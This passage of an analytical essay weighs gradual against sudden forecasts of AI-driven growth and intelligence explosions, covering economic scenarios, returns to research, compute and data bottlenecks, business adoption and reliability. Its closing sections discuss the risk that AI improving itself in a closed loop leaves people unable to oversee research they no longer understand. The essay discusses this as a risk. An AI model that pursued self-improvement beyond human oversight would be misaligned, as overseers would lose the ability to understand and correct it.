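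The deeper disagreement is over the step before full automation. An input-output table can show how fast machines could multiply once they can do every job, but not how soon that will be. Understanding AI finds the case vaguest here, where people assume that progress in thinking will carry over into the physical world. Korinek and colleagues assume that it mostly won't by 2030. In their model, research still depends on physical tasks, so even their fastest scenario leaves the stock of ideas less than 1% larger than without AI. They admit that this is probably too low, because they leave out some ways that research and automation speed each other up.

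Both sides could test their view by measuring how fast robots take over physical work. If the share of this work that people do starts to halve every ten years or less, double-digit growth becomes possible even after there are no cognitive tasks left to automate. The measure would count a robot only if a firm can afford to use it in place of a worker, so doing the job in a demonstration wouldn't be enough.

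### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. They set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3. They describe three possible paths for the American economy to 2030 but don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
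| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The baseline that Moll and Imas suggest is a little below the substantial scenario. The American public's expectations imply about the same result. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3%. The respondents weren't asked to forecast growth, and many might be surprised by the number.

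The extreme scenario is close to the five-year boom calculated earlier. According to the paper's curves, the share of tasks that people do falls by about 14% in the year to 2030, almost exactly the rate that would halve it in five years. Although σ is higher in the extreme scenario, growth is 15% instead of the boom's 20% because AI only roughly doubles productivity on the tasks it does, capital is scarce and many displaced workers are unemployed.

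In this model, capital affects GDP more than retraining does. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily investors supply capital, and the gain in GDP ranged from 21% to 43%. When they changed how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust, which largely determines how many of them lose their jobs, the gain ranged only from 29% to 37%. But the speed of wage adjustment greatly affects the workers themselves. If wages adjust at once, cognitive workers' pay ends up 42% lower than it would have been without AI, while if wages are very rigid, their pay holds up but 24% of them are unemployed.

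The extreme scenario also requires a very large amount of investment. By 2030, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Based on the paper's figures for capital and depreciation, reaching that level from mid-2026 would take more than two-thirds of American output over the whole period. Korinek and colleagues assumed that more capital would be available than historical saving implies, reasoning that investors around the world can finance data centres and that builders can finish them in a year or two. Foreign money would help, but other countries would presumably be building data centres too. The investment required makes the scenario hard to believe by 2030, even if AI is capable enough.

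Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. It also reports that some economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme case as more of a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing. More than one reviewer suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

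The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out advanced robots. If AI kept automating tasks at the extreme scenario's final pace, it would have automated all cognitive work about four years later, and growth would then depend on physical work.

### Amodei's 10–15%

Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas quote this as an example of the predictions they reject, along with an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

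Amodei's range isn't absurd under a weak-links model. Automating all cognitive work could multiply output by 2.7 if workers moved to other work and capital kept pace, which is enough for about seven years of growth at 15% or ten years at 10%. If capital stayed fixed, the same automation would sustain 15% growth for only about three years, or 10% for four. Reaching the lower end of the range would therefore require investing about half of output, a very large but imaginable increase, and reaching the upper end would require about two-thirds. Sustaining either rate into a second decade would require robots.

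So growth of 4–5% is the better central estimate for the next decade if people still do the physical work, mainly because capital takes a long time to build. That estimate is much less reliable if robots improve quickly.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet in which MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Three other people have added larger sums at the same odds. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from that earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

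MacAskill would narrowly win the bet in the extreme scenario, with growth per person of about 16% in the year to 2030. But Moll would win if growth were a steady 10% from now until 2033, even though that is twice the rate Moll and Imas consider reasonable and within the range Amodei predicted.

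## Recalculate AI progress if research judgement is automated

In the calculations for the whole economy, physical work and scarce capital limited growth most. They limit AI research less, because a company can improve its software on the chips it already has. If AI learned both to choose research problems and to run the experiments, AI progress might speed up long before economic growth did.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this could happen. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less.

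### How the loop works

In recursive self-improvement, better software (training methods, code and data) lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they improve the software again. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so each one is harder to find than the last, which slows this process.

The leading AI companies employ thousands of people, but automated research could add millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on a working day's task. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

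Whether so many researchers can outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas depends on r, the returns to research effort. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. In the usual model,

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant. Doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and doubling the quality of the software divides it by 2^β. Once AI does all the research, E doubles whenever A does, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but gets slower and slower.

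### What r might be

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is also entirely above 1, but the other two, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below it.

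Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months. The equation gives infinite progress about two months later, so it must have stopped describing reality by then.

The next table shows the results of the same method for other values of r, with β fixed at 1. Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good.

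| r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 1 day | 10 months |

Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals cover every row, so we can't use their data to distinguish a six-year process from a ten-month one. Even in the slowest row, AI progress doesn't stagnate.

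The estimates have other weaknesses. Counting paper authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The historical data measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one. Computing power also grew very quickly over the same years, and some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have come from the extra chips. That would make the true r lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out post-training, and including it would make r higher.

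The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although in practice researchers often duplicate each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this problem will get worse as companies add more agents and chips, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.4, but progress takes 31 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. So r shows whether a loop without people would speed up, but calculating how quickly also requires a separate estimate of λ or β.

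### Can the loop speed up with people in it?

Ho and Whitfill's r applies once AI does all of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines what happens while people still do part of it.

In this model a company has L researchers and a fixed number of chips. AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and people do the rest. Progress raises α, which Tadepalli calls capability. It also lets each chip do more work on the tasks AI can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Two limits apply. Total research can't exceed

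L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

however much AI labour the company has. This has the same exponent as output in an economy whose displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Total research also can't exceed L + X, where X is the work that the company's AI can supply, measured in human researchers.

The table shows the first limit as a multiple of L.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
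|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation. Neither figure comes from measuring how research tasks combine.

Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and σ is 0.3. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, even a billion AI workers can't raise total research above the equivalent of about 27,000 people. Now suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the chips can supply the work of only 1,000 people. Total research is then equivalent to 2,000 people, even though the limit set by the remaining human tasks has risen to 720,000. To get past both limits, AI has to gain new abilities and also get cheaper. Otherwise the company is either still limited by its people or spreading the same chips over more tasks.

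For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore has to do two things: at least double the work AI can do on the same chips, and at least double the human limit. Tadepalli estimates both from recent data:

- **Efficiency: 1.07 doublings.** The work AI can do per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold.
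- **Human limit: 3.45 doublings.** Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days on METR's tests. Tadepalli calculates that each such doubling automates 60% of the work still left to people, and credits software with 46% of the improvement.

Both figures are above 1, but the efficiency figure is only just above it. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. In another 37%, the human limit rose fast enough but efficiency didn't. Knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

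This is awkward for gradualists because the model already includes human bottlenecks, and they mostly don't decide the outcome. Lowering σ to 0.3 reduces the second figure from 3.45 to about 1.9, and lowering it to 0 still leaves about 1.35. A low σ alone can't stop the loop if the human share of research keeps shrinking fast enough.

But the human share may not be shrinking that fast. Tadepalli's inputs imply that it has fallen by about 92% a year since 2023. By Anthropic's measure, it fell by 44% a year, even if every task that AI leads counts as automated. Crediting software with 46% of that leaves about 24% a year. Under Tadepalli's formula, the share must fall by about 28% a year at σ = 0.61, or 45% at σ = 0.3, to keep the loop accelerating, so on Anthropic's figures the human limit would rise too slowly.

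The 60% figure probably explains much of the gap. It comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose because it could time and score them, and real research probably contains more very long projects. Growth in Anthropic's figures may also be about to speed up. If AI takes the lead on another 25% of the work in the next six months, the yearly rate will be about 56%.

### If people keep choosing the problems

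Suppose choosing problems and judging results make up 10% of research tasks and stay with people permanently, while AI does the other 90% in unlimited amounts. If σ is 0.3, research effort jumps to 27 times its old level and can't go any higher.

If progress rises in proportion to effort and β is 1, the first doubling of software quality takes about a week instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because ideas get harder to find while the amount of research stays the same. The fifth takes nearly four months and the sixth nearly eight. Software gets 32 times better in seven and a half months, and then improves more slowly than it does today.

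A real company wouldn't get unlimited AI labour overnight, so the burst of progress would be longer and flatter. But progress could be very sudden for a year even if gradualists are right that research taste will stay human.

AI 2027, the scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years, requires much larger speed-ups. For research to go a hundred times as fast, at most 1% of the original work can still take as long as before. Steve Newman made this objection in 2025, calling the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's model weakens the objection a little, because in it progress can still accelerate as long as the human work keeps shrinking, even though some always remains. But the objection holds if the last 1% is hard to automate.

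METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz interprets as putting AI several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. That is a reason to take the scenario's early stages seriously. It is much weaker evidence for the later stages because, by Amdahl's law, research can go twice as fast even if half the original work still goes at its old pace.

### If AI chooses them too

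The human limit then disappears, and r decides what happens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon be able to automate research judgement. In a passage that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results in both. He adds that AI works about ten times as fast as people.

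The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for much of the work, but an AI researcher with a new training method may have to train a large model to find out whether it works, while a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre. Training a large model takes chips and time, which also makes good judgement slower and more expensive to learn.

AI could also become better than people at choosing problems. Tadepalli's model treats this as another gain in efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Such an explosion plays a large part in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model treats the automation of research taste as a separate stage, after the automation of coding. Better taste could matter a great deal because it reduces the number of experiments needed. A researcher who finds a good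 method after ten experiments needs only a tenth of the computing power of one who needs a hundred. Superhuman judgement would relieve the shortage of chips as well as that of good human researchers.

### Computing power for experiments

The supply of chips is the most serious obstacle to AI improving itself without people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. Nearly all the rest went to experiments. If a million AI researchers replaced 1,000 people who shared 100,000 chips, the number of chips per researcher would fall from 100 to 0.1.

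Whether that matters depends on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, a million researchers can learn a lot from very few chips each. Developers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones. But according to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they make experiments and full-size training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

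Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Their answer ranged from hardly at all to very well, depending on their assumptions.

Many past improvements in software may also have depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If a company stopped adding chips, it might keep discovering methods it couldn't yet use.

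Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if algorithms improved only half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve r, and Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives values of r from 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1. The concession is significant because Forethought expects an explosion to get past most other obstacles. It also gives gradualists an argument that doesn't depend on any human ability.

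In practice, companies won't stop buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Progress could therefore remain very fast even if better software alone can't sustain an acceleration. But this loop depends on factories, power stations and investment, which take time, so people would have more warning.

### Data

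AI companies have already used much of the best writing on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, new text is on track to arrive too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get round this by training models on the models' own successful attempts. Chan and colleagues think the same approach suits AI research better than biology, because in AI research agents can try a change and measure the result.

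Forethought gives the fullest argument that data won't stop the loop. Better software, by definition, achieves the same ability with less computing power and data, so the loop doesn't need ever more data. It does need better data, which companies now get largely by recording human experts or asking AI to rebuild software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own examples, which is harder.

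AI might also be worse at using a new method it invents than at using the old one. Today's models learned about transformers from the many articles and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it.

Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but argues that they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer than expected, later steps would still be quicker than earlier ones. In the calculation above, progress would then take 26 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

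The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In that calculation, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster. If the cost of good data grew by more than 31% with each doubling, relative to everything else, the acceleration would stop. That could happen if it got steadily harder to set problems that a very capable AI could still learn from. Forethought makes the general point that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

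Forethought thinks a lack of data could also significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but very little that demonstrates research taste. For a gradualist whose forecast relies on human judgement as a bottleneck, this point is more useful than any claim about what happens after that research is automated.

### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, so about six doublings of that length would have to happen during a single run.

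Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the time it takes to go once around the loop is a neglected limit on AI progress. Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity in a finite time unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it stays fixed, progress can still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, and successive generations speed up research by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year, research is about 33,000 times as fast. A minimum training time therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't make progress slow enough for people to adapt.

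Companies can also avoid some of the wait by continuing to improve one model through post-training instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods that shorten the training needed to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either can go.

### How strong is the loop now?

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But he argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. According to Smith's summary, Naam makes four points:

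- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in AI's abilities should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

METR's report, published six weeks later, is good evidence against the last point. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has required more resources. This finding supports Naam's point about resources.

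Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to calculate the strength of the loop. They measure AI's abilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort about doubles the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
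3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which requires each point to add about 15%.

The best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer was very likely too high, so the loop was probably further below the threshold than this figure implies. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by its own power.

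Naam's range is lower still. If the other steps are right and the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, each point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, and 16 points would make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. METR's estimates imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, that speedup is equivalent to a little over 3% per point. METR's doubling is therefore close to the upper end of the range that Naam's claim implies, even though it looks like a refutation of him.

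This average probably understates the current strength of the loop, because much of AI's contribution is recent. If the entire gain had come with the last four points, it would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues expect that newer systems are approaching the level at which the loop sustains itself. Naam's calculation therefore describes the recent past fairly well, but it would be risky to base a forecast about 2028 on it.

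The first step may also overestimate progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, each unit of effort produces less progress than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

### Faster research without faster everything else

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one because algorithms are easy to test.

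They also expect growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of its own development until another part becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if two steps take equally long, making one almost instant only about halves the total time. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Forethought thinks a narrow acceleration would soon become a broad one. A system trained to play chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same learning method, AlphaZero, to train systems that mastered each game. Automated researchers might invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, and other AI systems could then use it to learn ordinary jobs. This is plausible, since people learn accountancy and physics with brains that evolved for neither. But nobody has built such a method yet,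 and this route to a broad acceleration depends on AI finding one.

### What separates a gradual forecast from a sudden one

| Quantity | Gradual | Sudden | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the human share of research due to better software | Below about 28–45%, depending on σ | Above that | About 24% from Anthropic's figures, 69% from Tadepalli's |
| r when the number of chips is fixed | Below 1 | Above 1 | 1.2 to 1.9, or 0.6 to 0.95 if half of past progress needed more chips |
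| Research gained per point of AI ability | Below 15% | Above 15% | Roughly 3% to 9% on average, and probably rising |
| Time to go around the loop | Stays at months | Keeps shrinking | Three months or more for large training runs, less for post-training |

A forecast of sudden progress needs both of the first two quantities to favor it. A forecast of gradual progress needs only one of them to favor gradual progress, although a company could still have a short burst of very fast progress before that quantity limited it. The third quantity provides an ongoing check on the whole loop, and the fourth mostly limits how extreme the acceleration can get.

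It is better to rely on the value of r with a fixed number of chips. The human share of research is already falling, and anyone who forecasts that it will stop falling has to name the task where it will stop. A shortage of chips would slow AI researchers however good their judgement became, unless that judgement let them learn far more from each experiment.

AI companies could now measure how much their research progress depends on labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each and comparing their progress. More easily, companies could ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If extra researchers would make little difference without extra computing power, a million AI researchers would be unlikely to cause an explosion in AI progress.

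## Allow for slow adoption and for limits people choose to keep

An AI company could automate its own research while most of its customers kept working much as before. Two arguments for gradual change therefore still apply even if AI can do all cognitive work. Organisations may need decades to reorganise around AI, and people may choose to reserve for humans some work that machines could do.

### Four stages

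In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a 2025 essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to change a great deal. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the path from a new ability to its economic effects into four stages. The table compares his software example with the history of electric power.

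| Stage | AI in software | Electricity in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Developers train models that can write code | Scientists work out the principles of electromagnetism |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | Manufacturers build electrical machinery |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn how to use them dependably | Owners swap steam power for electricity and change little else |
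| Adaptation | The industry reorganises around cheap code | Owners rearrange factories around the assembly line |

Early adoption depends mainly on how fast individual users learn. Adaptation is slower because it often requires many people to agree on new rules, jobs and laws. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the delay's drawbacks.

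Narayanan thinks adaptation has barely started, even in software. He speculates that if code becomes cheap enough, each team might have custom programs, and there might be little need for software companies. Individual programmers can't bring about that change by using better tools.

Slow adoption could also hold back AI's abilities. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, contrasts the chess system AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken about 20 years because developers have to test each version on real roads. It also quotes the essay's example of sepsis-prediction software that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This argument is reasonable for medicine or management but much weaker for mathematics and coding, where AI has improved fastest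 and can practise in the laboratory.

### Why electrification took forty years

Before electricity, a factory had one huge steam engine that drove all its machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit.

For example, suppose power makes up 5% of a factory's costs. If switching to electricity halves the power bill, total costs fall by only 2.5%. But electricity can also power machines anywhere in the factory, so the owner can arrange them to follow the steps of production. If the new layout lets the same workers make 30% more, the labour cost of each item falls by 23%.

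To get that larger gain, somebody had to invent the assembly line, and owners had to rearrange their factories and change how they hired and trained people. Governments also had to write new labour laws. Narayanan says the whole process took 40 years.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who replaced only the engine. On this view, very large gains could still follow today's small ones. But we would also see small gains if AI weren't much use to most companies, so disappointing early results can't confirm the theory.

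### Reliability

Redesigning a business around AI is risky if you don't know when the AI will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan's team found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times each on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 in airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the software tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked the models how confident they were.

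Narayanan distinguished an AI that always gets the same 70% of cases right from one that fails unpredictably. The team's formula for consistency gives a model a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. The first AI gets the maximum score of 1 because it either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The second, with a 70% chance of success at every task, scores only 0.16 over many attempts.

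Consistency was low even in the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. If a company handles 1,000 refunds a day and can't predict which 100 the agent will get wrong, someone has to check all 1,000. If the agent could flag those 100, someone would need to check only those.

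The study covers only two sets of tasks, and newer models have come out since. It also offers some weak evidence that reliability needn't take decades. Models became noticeably better at estimating their chance of success and broke fewer rules, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained them for both. Other kinds of reliability may improve once developers aim for them too.

### How far adoption has got

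The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% were using it to produce goods or services in September 2023. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function. On that wider measure, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Use is higher among large firms, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. If the overall figure keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of American businesses will use AI in about three years and 90% in about eight.

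Other measures are much higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

But many of these firms use it very little. The executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week with AI, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI made them twice as fast during that time, they would get about 4% more done. The 2025 essay, as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, cites an earlier study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

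Few firms have noticed much effect from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or about half a per cent a year. In Census figures for last winter, quoted by Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms were using AI, 94.6% had said the same.

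*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users very quickly, but the next 100 million took about a year. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

### Could AI do the reorganising?

*Lab vs. Life* suggests, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to change the job. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but a capable AI might redesign an office itself. It could study how a company works, plan a better process, rewrite the software and train the staff. The paper also suggests that nimble new firms could adopt AI early and win customers from more cautious ones, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

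*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that electricity is the wrong comparison, because earlier tools helped people think and act while AI can do the thinking itself. On this view, the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about the technology. The article still concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. That concession matters more for a forecast of economic change than whether AI should be called "normal".

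How much time AI could save depends on what the reorganisation involves. An insurer might need ten years to rebuild its business around AI, with six spent designing new processes, writing software and retraining staff, and four spent getting agreement from regulators, unions and customers. An AI that did the first part instantly would cut the ten years to four, or a twenty-year reorganisation with the same proportions to eight. So the reply gives a good reason to shorten the gradualists' timetable, but not to expect the whole economy to change within months.

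New firms can skip the rebuilding, but they still have to grow. Suppose firms built around AI start with 1% of a market. They need about 21 years to reach half the market if their sales grow 25% a year faster than everyone else's, and less than seven if their sales double every year relative to everyone else's. New firms could also have built electric factories from scratch, but electrification still took decades, partly because nobody knew the best layout at first. AI might find the best way to organize office work much sooner.

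The 2026 evidence on ordinary businesses mostly supports the gradualists. Businesses' use of AI is rising steadily, but few see large effects. Even software teams that use AI to write almost all their code still employ engineers.

Some evidence supports the critics. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms, as we would expect if new firms were going to lead the change. AI companies have also reorganised very quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. These companies are hardly typical, since they build the tools and do most of their work on computers. But AI research needs only a few organisations to change how they work, and these companies show that determined ones can adapt within about a year.

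Most of the surveys also describe people using AI as an assistant, so they can't show how fast companies would change if AI could manage the change itself. The market share of firms built around AI would be a better test, but none of these surveys measures it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Human review and legal responsibility

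People can also slow automation on purpose. The 2025 essay, as *Lab vs. Life* quotes it, predicts that a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. In his keynote, Narayanan says that for now a company can combine any two of a general-purpose agent, a high-stakes job and full automation, but not all three.

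Legal liability gives companies more reason to keep a person involved, because they can't pass the blame to their software. Rabanser and colleagues cite a British Columbia tribunal case that confirmed companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers.

But liability alone may not keep the reviewer in place once the AI improves. Suppose a human check costs $5 and catches every mistake, and each mistake would cost the company $1,000. If the AI gets one case in 100 wrong, checking saves an average of $10 per case, which is more than the check costs. If the AI gets one case in 1,000 wrong, checking saves only $1, and the company has good reason to stop. A legislature would then have to require a reviewer, or customers would have to insist on one.

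Narayanan wants people to keep this role even where AI could manage without them. He wrote on aisnakeoil in September that people needn't supervise every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can understand and redirect it. AI that improves itself in a closed loop could destroy that balance, so he considers it a better target for regulation than, say, the amount of computing power a developer uses.

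### Restraint on self-improvement

The leading companies now say something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* acknowledged that self-improving AI could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood. It said "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, reported that people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release its systems.

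OpenAI has also changed its goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that the company had planned to build a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. It now expects AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, in tandem with people. The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. This matters a lot for a forecast because better models would remove a technical limit, while a limit OpenAI chose would last until the company changed its mind.

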